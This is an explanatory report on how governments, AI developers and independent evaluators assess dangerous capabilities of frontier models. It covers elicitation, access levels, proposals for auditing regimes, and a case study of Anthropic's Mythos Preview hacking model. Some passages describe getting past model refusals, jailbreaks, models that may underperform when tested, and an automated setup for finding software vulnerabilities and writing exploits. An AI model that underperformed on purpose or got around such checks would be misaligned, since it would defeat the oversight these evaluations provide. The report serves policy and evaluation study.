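# Who assesses what advanced AI can do: governments and private developers

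## What a capability assessment is and who carries it out

A capability assessment measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, especially anything that might cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone develop a biological weapon. It includes abilities the model may not show in ordinary use. Frontier developers, the few firms that build the most capable models, test their own models before releasing them. Since late 2023, several governments have set up institutes that test the same models, and a small number of non-profit and private evaluators also test them.

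Many testers, both public and private, work on the same few models. This raises the questions of whether government testers mostly catch up with what firms and researchers already know, what they can add that no firm can, and whether they should mainly oversee and coordinate the largest developers and leave most of the measuring to others. The answers depend a good deal on what an assessment consists of, because some parts are easier for whoever trained the model and others for whoever understands the threat.

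### From a threat to a judgement of risk

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an assessment down into a capability, a task meant to show it, a system under test (including its version and settings), a set of inputs, a metric and a baseline for comparison. How testers fit these together is easiest to follow through an example, such as the worry that someone with no technical training could use a chatbot to break into a company's network.

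Testers first define the threat by working out who the attacker is, which steps that person couldn't do alone, and where the model's help would make up the difference. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that these details change the test. If the worry is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's, perhaps copied from records of real beginners at work. The paper adds that mapping a threat in detail often requires highly sensitive information about hostile groups and their methods, which is one reason to think a government might do this part better than a company.

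Testers can't try a model out on a real company, so they build substitute tasks. Some are banks of questions, and others are puzzles in which an AI agent (a model with software tools that acts over many steps) has to find a "flag" hidden in a practice computer system. Specialists may also probe the model by hand, which is called red-teaming, and in human uplift studies researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Substitute tasks can mislead because a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the others. AISI's testers found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work.

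Elicitation, the third step, means getting the model to perform as well as it can. AISI's methods include rewording prompts, adjusting settings, extra training, building software around the model ("scaffolding") and getting past the developer's built-in refusals. Testers who tune their methods on the same tasks they later score will overstate the model's ability, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

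Scoring is simple when the agent either finds the flag or does not. For written answers, experts draw up a marking guide, and either they or a second language model do the marking. Assessors also have to decide whether to measure the average attempt or the best one. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000. A government can learn from one such success that the task is possible, and Apple can learn to expect automated submissions in bulk, but neither can learn how often the agent would succeed.

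To interpret a score, assessors usually compare it with the performance of human experts or earlier models. UK AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, though those estimates could be too high or too low. It also compared models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The average number of steps completed on the same computing budget rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

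The last step is to judge what the results mean for risk, and this is where testers have the least evidence. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of 2026, it concluded from the model's success on one practice network that Mythos Preview could at least attack small and weakly defended targets on its own. The model failed on a second network, which imitated industrial machinery, but AISI declined to infer that it was bad at attacking such machinery, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the exercise. Tests can also overstate ability. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, so a model may do well on a test without having the broader ability the test is meant to measure.

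### Measuring, auditing and deciding

Public debate about "AI testing" tends to confuse several jobs that need different evidence. Testers assess capability when they switch off a model's refusals and see whether it can, for example, take over a practice network. Whether a member of the public could get the same help from the commercial product depends on its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep users from reaching the model's dangerous abilities. Testers check these by leaving them on and looking for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what the safeguards are meant to prevent.

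Confusing a model's capabilities with its safeguards is an easy and serious mistake. A model that refuses every request will score zero on a capability test, even though its capabilities haven't changed. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note cases in which developers report results only with safeguards in place, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak.

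An audit is about the firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Such an auditor would want to know things that benchmark scores don't measure, such as how well the firm guards the model against theft, what its staff use unreleased models for, and whether managers pressed the safety team for an early sign-off.

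Somebody then has to decide whether to release, delay or restrict the model, based on commercial considerations as well as test results. UK AISI has been careful not to claim this decision. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, it says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. A government that finds something alarming may well influence the decision, but officials might also measure a capability well without affecting what happens to the model, or have a large effect by relying on what the firm told them.

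### How a weak test makes a capable model look harmless

UK AISI has a practice network named The Last Ones, which it estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested could finish the exercise with a budget under 30 million tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the budget caps how many it may use before the test stops.) A tester who ended every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, and might have reported that AI models could not yet carry out an attack of this length, even though some of the same models could do so with a larger budget.

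The token budget has a large effect elsewhere in cyber work. AISI's researchers estimate a model's time horizon, which here means how long a skilled human would need for tasks at which the model has an 80% chance of success. For one recent model, the time horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when they raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task.

These numbers follow a rough rule. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by UK AISI with the security firm Irregular, reports that success rises approximately with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. This 25-fold increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, each adding a little over 5 points. If the trend continued,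 the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that another 100 million. A single run with the 50-million limit cost only around $10 on average, so the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

How far this generalises is uncertain. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can with code. Results from METR, a non-profit evaluator, suggest that the pattern may not hold for all software tasks either. Still, a low score on a small budget provides almost no reassurance about cyber capabilities, which have worried governments most in 2026.

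*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a capability claim that omits the conditions of elicitation is a claim about only one testing configuration. Developers have accepted this, at least in writing. One firm, in a safety framework reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

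*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) acknowledges that this supports two policies that are in tension. If a developer cannot establish the most that others will get its model to do, withholding the model from the public is a rational precaution. But the same uncertainty is also a reason to give independent parties the resources for the elicitation that the developer cannot do alone, and to make developers disclose their test conditions. Testing matters most before the release of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter, because the developer cannot control it afterwards.

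### Why the developer starts ahead, and what outsiders get to see

Developers have a clear advantage in elicitation. Their staff have versions of the model saved at intervals during training, so they can watch an ability appear, whereas outsiders usually get access when the model is nearly finished. They also know what went into the training data. They control the computing power, which on the evidence above is a major factor in scores, and they can keep testing for as long as their managers allow. AISI's requests to developers reflect this advantage. It asks for regular technical discussions about elicitation techniques and for developers' internal results, so that it can calibrate its own.

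The advantage has limits, though. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers are poorly placed to anticipate every risk their systems pose to the outside world, that close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts, and that a firm racing to market has a conflict of interest in deciding how much testing is enough. More computing power does not fix any of these weaknesses. Outside assessors bring independence and sometimes knowledge of the threat, but they often lack the access to make much use of either.

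Charnock and colleagues sort the possible arrangements by how far inside the model the evaluator can reach.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it gains | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the product on sale | Little, since safeguards hide the model's full ability and harm may already have begun | Least |
| Black-box | Send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, earlier saved versions, or a version trained without refusals | Warning before release, though results depend heavily on elicitation technique | Little |
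| Grey-box | Also train the model further on chosen data, and see the probabilities behind each word it produces | A better estimate of the upper limit | Clues to the model's size and design |
| White-box | Also read and alter the model's internal states, and train it towards any objective | Abilities that questioning alone can miss entirely | Reconstruction of parts of the model |

The firm can reduce the dangers in the last column by keeping the model on its own servers or having evaluators work on site. AISI routinely asks for a version without refusals, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further, which already includes some of the access in the grey-box row. An evaluator who can only query the model can't be sure whether a failure reflects inability, a refusal, or a model that underperforms when tested. Seeing the model's written reasoning helps distinguish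 these.

Besides depth of access to the model, Charnock and colleagues count information and time, and outside evaluators have often lacked enough of either. For one review, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the firm's internal results, which was useful but left METR relying on the firm's word. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI says its lightest, fully automated round of tests takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and its most thorough round takes several weeks. To cope with short deadlines, it settles its methods and drafts the outline of its report before the model arrives. A few days of testing seems unlikely to uncover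 much that the developer missed in months, unless the evaluators already know what to look for.

### The institutions

The most important developers here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though Microsoft, Meta and xAI also build large models. Developers run the first tests, choose what to publish and, unless a government intervenes, decide whether to release a model. Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models they did not build, generally by agreement with the developer. Brundage and colleagues say the public rarely sees the terms of these agreements.

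Governments started this work late but moved quickly. Britain formed a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023. That November, at the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute to give governments an empirical understanding of what advanced models can do. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, whether they can act without human oversight, and how strong their safeguards are. It changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

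The United States founded its institute in the same month as Britain, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". It was given a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI, in autumn 2026. CAISI is developers' main contact in the federal government for testing, and it focuses on capabilities relevant to national security.

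Neither institute began with a legal power to demand a model, so both had to ask developers for access. In April 2024 they agreed to work together on tests. At the Seoul summit that May, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. The American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI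 therefore has considerably better access than an ordinary customer, but only with the firms' consent.

Two other public bodies assess models under different arrangements. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave a formal role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may choose whether to cooperate further, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. The EU AI Office, founded in 2024 as part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and can require documents and conduct its own evaluations.

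### What to ask of each case

To tell whether officials mostly learn what AI models can do after others already know, one has to look at particular models and incidents and find out who knew first: the developer, an independent researcher, an official, or an attacker. The institutions' descriptions of themselves will not show this.

The knowledge lag, the time between when the developer learns of a capability or incident and when the responsible officials do, also matters. A lag of one day may only mean that the firm called promptly, which is evidence of a good relationship but not of skill in testing. A long lag may mean that the firm concealed what it knew, or that no official was responsible for taking the call.

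The government might have found something new, independently confirmed the firm's result, or supplied secret knowledge about who could exploit the capability. Even if it had nothing to add to the measurement, it might have been the only party able to warn every bank and hospital at once.

According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and CAISI have found safety issues before release that developers then fixed. This suggests that official testing affects what developers release and is more than a formality. It does not show that officials found a capability the developer didn't know about, since a tester can find a flaw in a model's safeguards without learning anything new about what the model can do.

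The public evidence on all four points is incomplete and probably biased. AISI withholds some results because they contain sensitive material, and the NSA's benchmark is classified, so the public record will be missing some government contributions. Developers choose what to disclose about their own tests, and they have commercial reasons to present a discovery as theirs.

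## Published proposals for dividing the work

Four proposals published between 2021 and 2026 divide AI testing between governments, developers and outside evaluators. All four give some of the work to the state and some to private organizations, but they differ on which tests belong where, and on whether officials who run few tests themselves can still oversee the people who run them.

### Governments that measure for themselves

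The oldest proposal, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), came out more than two years before Britain and the United States founded their testing institutes. Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that governments should measure AI themselves and do so continuously, much as they already track inflation and road traffic. They were worried mainly about technologies such as face recognition and manipulated video, which had spread before officials understood them. Governments tended to convene experts whenever a problem came up, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard. Under their proposal, officials would follow scores on public tests, count research papers, try out products on sale and watch which firms were using large amounts of computing power, since that gives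 some warning of who is about to build a highly capable system.

Whittlestone and Clark gave three reasons for assessing AI inside government. Analysts who work alongside policymakers are more likely to measure what a decision depends on. The work also trains officials who can advise other departments. And a government with its own datasets and tools can turn them to new questions without depending on a contractor. They would still contract out much of the technical work, provided that officials set the objectives and kept the core data. They recognized that the plan could fail if the new office produced measurements that policymakers didn't use in their decisions.

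In one of their examples, academics drew public attention to a problem before the government did. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades, which built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, reported that commercial face-analysis systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. NIST followed in 2019 with a much larger study, which evaluated more than 100 face-recognition systems and included 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis.

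In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to company information, so officials would see only what an ordinary customer could. That probably mattered little in 2021, when so much AI research was public, but today it would exclude the most important cases, such as unreleased models. *The Closing Window* (2026) also argues that governments should track AI capabilities, but through mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers. Without these measures, a firm could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

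Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, private money would pay for measurement that served narrow commercial interests. Governments did act, so the prediction was never fully tested, but Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe a somewhat similar market in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They find that frontier developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read.

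### Choosing the tester to fit the test

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine inspection regimes, almost all American, from other risky industries. These included the regimes for aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants. For each, they asked who develops the test, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the regulator supervises those firms.

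The authors found that public bodies tend to do more where an audit is "critical", which they explain on three grounds.

The first is risk. If a failure could badly hurt people outside the firm, or if nobody knows how much harm it could do, an independent auditor is worth some extra cost and delay. Auditors chosen by the firm have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be chosen again.

Another reason to assign some tests to public bodies is that the results can be sensitive. If a test finds that a model can help with a weapon, the test record shows how to get that help. Public bodies already have staff with security clearances and can protect such records.

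The third reason is that checking a developer's claims about a new model may take weeks of specialised and intrusive work, whereas a radio device can go through a standard procedure. Outsiders would presumably find it hard to tell whether the auditor had done that work thoroughly, so it matters more that the auditor has no incentive to skimp.

Under this logic, a policymaker first asks how critical an audit is, then who has or could acquire the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. The second question matters more when the audit is less critical. The policymaker then picks an auditor with the qualities that the two answers call for. For AI, public bodies or experts they appoint would test for critical risks when the tests need grey-box or white-box access or produce sensitive information. A private market under public supervision would handle audits of how a firm governs itself,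 most security audits, and benchmarks that need only queries to the model.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison describes what regulators do and doesn't measure whether it works. The comparison also can't establish how critical AI is. They scored each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as risk, sensitivity and market concentration, and averaged the scores. Company accounts came out at 1.43, aviation at 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity at 2.66. For AI they could only give a range, from 1.7 to 2.86, which runs from below the score for the cybersecurity of defence contractors to above the score for nuclear power. Anyone who uses the scheme therefore has to decide beforehand how dangerous AI is, and Stein and colleagues make their main recommendation conditional on policymakers sharing their view of the risk.

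### Who should write the tests

The organisation that writes a test need not be the one that runs it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, consider the writing separately and describe four ways to arrange it:

- A government institute writes the test itself. Secrets stay safe and the author is independent, but the work is expensive and does nothing to help other evaluators develop.
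- The institute writes it jointly with contractors, which brings in specialist knowledge at the price of more coordination.
- The institute or a developer funds a third party to write it independently. This leaves room for experiment and replication, though officials have less control over quality.
- The developer writes it. Nobody has better expertise or access, and nobody has a stronger interest in a favourable result.

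The paper refers to nine criteria for choosing among these and sets out eight under numbered headings. Four concern the risk: what specialist knowledge it requires, whether the work involves classified information, how urgent the test is, and whether the test writer's incentives favour preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily an outsider could verify that the finished test works.

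Officials apply the criteria in two steps. They first rule out anyone who lacks the clearance, access or expertise to write the test. They then choose the most suitable of the remaining candidates, considering who would be quickest and who is independent enough given the stakes. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, they also consider whether a public body could detect a bad test. This gives developers a legitimate role, since a firm's conflict of interest matters less when others can check its work.

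Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to biological weapons and reach different answers for two kinds of test. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon may need classified information and deep access to the model, so a government institute should write it in-house. A study of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological information needs subject experts but no classified information. For that, they would have governments fund several third parties and perhaps also require developers to write tests. They warn against overestimating how much of this work needs a security clearance, because many useful tests are about ordinary laboratory methods and troubleshooting. A risk to national security is therefore not enough reason to reserve the testing for government.

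### The case for mainly private auditors

Brundage and colleagues prefer a system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", partly because models and their risks change quickly and governments adapt slowly. They also say that most governments have persistent trouble building and keeping specialist skill at scale.

Their remaining argument is that governments will in any case regulate AI, enforce the rules and use the technology for national security, so if they also did most of the auditing, one institution would hold nearly all the power over oversight. This argument would still apply if governments had excellent testers. A developer that thought an official measurement was wrong would have no other credible measurement to set against it, and the public could not tell which side was right.

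Under this scheme, the government decides how independent and competent an auditor must be, accredits or supervises auditors, and punishes negligent work. The proposal recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It also defines four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company.

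The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. The authors count METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first audits to reach even the lowest level, and they say that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. They are therefore comparing existing governments, whose faults are familiar, with a private profession that is still mostly a plan. Some of the co-authors also work at METR and Apollo Research, which would be obvious candidates for the work. This is a reason to look closely at how private auditors have behaved elsewhere, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

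Kalkar and colleagues cite credit rating agencies as a discouraging example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities. A bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. The government had officially designated these agencies, so accreditation alone did not prevent the problem. Brundage and colleagues recognize the danger. They want standard terms to stop firms from shopping for a friendly auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Kalkar and colleagues go further and would require developers to pay into a common fund, with a separate administrator choosing the evaluator.

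### Three tests under the four schemes

Three example tests illustrate how the proposals differ: whether a new model has enough knowledge to help build a nuclear weapon, how it scores on a public set of programming problems, and how well its developer protects it from theft. None of the proposals covers exactly these tests, so the entries below apply each proposal's criteria to them.

| Proposal | Nuclear-weapons knowledge | Public coding benchmark | Audit of the firm's security |
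|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark | Government, drawing on classified data, but only for models already on sale | Government tracks the scores and may contract out the work | Outside the scheme, since officials get no inside access |
| Stein and colleagues | A public body or experts it appoints | Private evaluators under public supervision | Private auditors under supervision, with an exception for some sensitive audits |
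| Thurnherr and colleagues (writing the test only) | A government institute, in-house | A funded third party or the developer | Outside the scheme, since it covers only tests of models |
| Brundage and colleagues | Within the scope of a private audit, with public testing as a possible supplement | Private auditors, as a small part of a wider audit | Private auditors with inside access |

The proposals agree most about the nuclear test. An assessor marking the answers has to know which would work, and that knowledge may itself be secret. Thurnherr and colleagues note that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas of national security. The private scheme is least suited to this test. An auditor without a clearance could probably confirm that the firm had arranged a nuclear test and acted on the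 result, but couldn't judge whether the test was good.

The coding benchmark seems as easy to place, because the questions are public and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Officials would learn little by running it again, although they might want a record of the trend. But a test can move from one category to another. An evaluator could start with routine programming questions, add software tools and the kind of token budget that raised scores in UK AISI's cyber tests, and end up measuring the ability to attack a network. Stein and colleagues partly allow for this by grouping tests that use elaborate tools with those that need deep access. A government that left all coding tests to the market would need a way to notice when one had begun to measure a dangerous capability.

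The schemes differ most on who should audit security, and two don't cover it. Stein and colleagues assign most such audits to private firms because the methods are mature and the findings usually harmless, but they make an exception for "certain kinds of security audits" whose findings could hurt the public if they got out. That exception may cover the most important part of an AI developer's security audit. In their case study of nuclear power plants, public bodies judge the cybersecurity and help collect the evidence. A developer whose model a foreign intelligence service wants to steal resembles a nuclear plant more than an ordinary software company, and governments probably have the best information about that service. A commercial auditor could check the developer's ordinary precautions, such as who has access to the model files, while officials with security clearances assessed how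 well those precautions would hold up against a foreign state.

### Whether overseers should also test

All the proposals include public oversight of private evaluators, but they differ on how officials would become good at overseeing them. Stein and colleagues advise government institutes to build expertise by auditing advanced models themselves. Kalkar and colleagues think the body that approves evaluators should not run evaluations, because this would create a conflict of interest. An agency would indeed face one if it competed with the evaluators it licensed or had to judge a method it had invented. A government could avoid this by having separate bodies test models and license evaluators, provided the testers shared what they learned with the licensers.

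The proposals differ partly on timing. Stein and colleagues report that in several industries, including aviation and healthcare, public bodies learned through continued access to information and then wrote more standard guidelines. Over time, these guidelines allowed private auditors to take over work that officials had done directly. Thurnherr and colleagues expect something similar for AI. They propose that governments bear some of the early costs of a private market for two to four years, then concentrate on supervising it. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the work from early on. That is riskier while the tests are still unsettled, because an official who has never tried to draw out a model's full ability may not recognise someone else's weak attempt.

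### Is the problem governments, or what they pay?

The case for private auditors depends heavily on the claim that governments can't keep up technically. Brundage and colleagues make this claim without giving figures for staff or pay. Thurnherr and colleagues are less definite. They say that officials are cautious with taxpayers' money, that bureaucratic inertia makes new expertise slow to build, and that private firms often attract the specialists. But they say public bodies can build expertise over time if they have enough resources, especially when the public cares about the risk.

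Other industries suggest that governments can do highly technical work. Stein and colleagues estimate that American public bodies have about 1,200 staff for auditing medical devices and about 1,800 for aviation, and that 70 to 90% of them are technical specialists. They scale these figures to the American AI industry, whose size at the time they put at $25 billion, and get 100 to 200 staff based on medical devices and 600 to 900 based on aviation. The method is rough, since the same adjustment turns about 40 people in nuclear cybersecurity into 1,250 to 2,000. They conclude only that a country like the United States would need hundreds of people to audit AI, which would be a large office for AI testing but an ordinary size for a government office.

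A large staff doesn't guarantee good oversight. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against too much self-certification and deference to the manufacturer. Aviation regulators had plenty of technical officials, so a lack of engineers alone doesn't explain what went wrong.

Funding and pay look like the most fixable part of the problem, since a legislature can change a salary cap if it keeps experts away. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect an oversight body from the funding restrictions and salary caps that apply to government-run organisations. Legislatures have already found ways to fund expensive oversight without relying on general taxation. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the official review of their clinical trials, and publicly traded companies must help fund the accounting oversight board.

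Higher salaries would help less with political change. A new administration can alter an institute's priorities or renegotiate its agreements with developers, as happened to CAISI, and experienced staff may leave as a result. This disadvantage of government work is one reason Kalkar and colleagues want to insulate an oversight body from politics. Government procurement is also slow, though Stein and colleagues think agencies could respond faster by keeping a pool of accredited outside experts to appoint at short notice.

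Private evaluators, like governments, lack the developers' inside access and computing power, and they also have a staffing problem. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and cite concerns that shared social circles and ideas about risk could weaken scrutiny. A government that began paying market salaries would recruit from the same pool, so until more people train as evaluators, some of the expertise it gained would come from the private auditors it was supposed to supervise.

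## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer finds a hacking capability and tells the government

In early 2026 Anthropic trained a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was far better at breaking into software than its earlier models. Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public, but gave it to selected companies so they could fix their products. It also briefed American officials, and AISI tested the model in Britain. According to the published evidence, Anthropic found the capability first. It is harder to establish how long officials took to learn of it and whether their tests found anything new.

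The case involves two skills: finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use, and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's makers don't yet know about.

### What Anthropic's testers found

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of its tests, staff began using an early version on 24 February. Because of worrying signs during training, they first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which they had never done before. According to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to find out how hackers could misuse its models, tried it that month while at a wedding in Bali and was stunned by the results.

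*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of this work. In one experiment, testers gave models a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript and asked for working exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The target was easier than a real browser because the testers had left out the "sandbox" that normally contains an attack. Nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, though Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when testers removed both. The experiment is good evidence of a jump in exploit writing, but it doesn't show that the model could take over an ordinary user's Firefox.

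The team looked for new flaws by putting a program and its source code in an isolated container and giving the model a prompt of about a paragraph that asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and had a final copy check whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model for exploits in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is relevant to the worry about novice attackers because the engineers supplied little of the skill.

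Outsiders could check only a small part of this. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint that will later let Anthropic prove it held a given document at the time. They acknowledged that some of their claims were difficult to verify in the meantime. The hashes also can't show whether a bug is serious. As evidence of severity, Anthropic reported that expert contractors, whom it was paying, agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.

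### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and a programme for using it defensively. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose members often maintain widely used code with little money. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

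Anthropic chose to withhold the model from the public. It states in the system card that its voluntary safety policy did not require this. Anthropic monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. It therefore relied heavily on choosing the right partners and keeping everyone else out. Hawley's *Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI Reportedly Accessed by Unauthorized Group Days After Launch* relays a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

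By 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the firm was adding about 150 organisations. In October it moved the members into a broader scheme that gives vetted security professionals three levels of access to its models.

### Who knew, and when

The public learned of the model earlier than Anthropic intended. On 26 March, Fortune reported that the firm had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that some customers were already trying the model.

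Outside evaluators also had access to the model by then. METR tested an early version in March. In May it added the model to its public chart of time horizons, estimating that the model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

It is less clear when officials found out. On 7 April Anthropic said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with American officials, but did not say when the discussions had begun. The model's system card also lists government organisations among the outside testers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 21 April, says Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department,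 was reportedly testing the model, and the NSA was using it.

Other officials heard later. California's cybersecurity centre (CAL-CSIC) issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), three weeks after the announcement. The bulletin gave a date for the announcement that was a week too late. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reported that Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and a House of Representatives committee in mid-May.

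| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version | 0 |
| March | METR tests an early version | 5 to 35 |
| 26 March | A leak reveals the model, and Anthropic confirms that it exists | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing, and says it is already talking to US officials | 42 |
| By 14 April | AISI publishes its first results | 49 at most |
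| 17 April | Anthropic and White House officials meet | 52 |
| By 21 April | Anthropic has briefed CISA and the Commerce Department | 56 at most |
| 28 April | California's cybersecurity centre issues its bulletin | 63 |
| 7 and 8 May | Anthropic briefs federal chief information officers | 72 and 73 |
| 13 May | AISI publishes results for a newer version | 78 |
| Mid-May | Anthropic briefs the House Homeland Security Committee | About 80 |

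For the best-informed American officials, the knowledge lag was at most six weeks. It was probably shorter, since Anthropic's staff needed some time after 24 February to find out what the model could do. The date of the first briefing isn't in the public record, so a more exact figure isn't possible.

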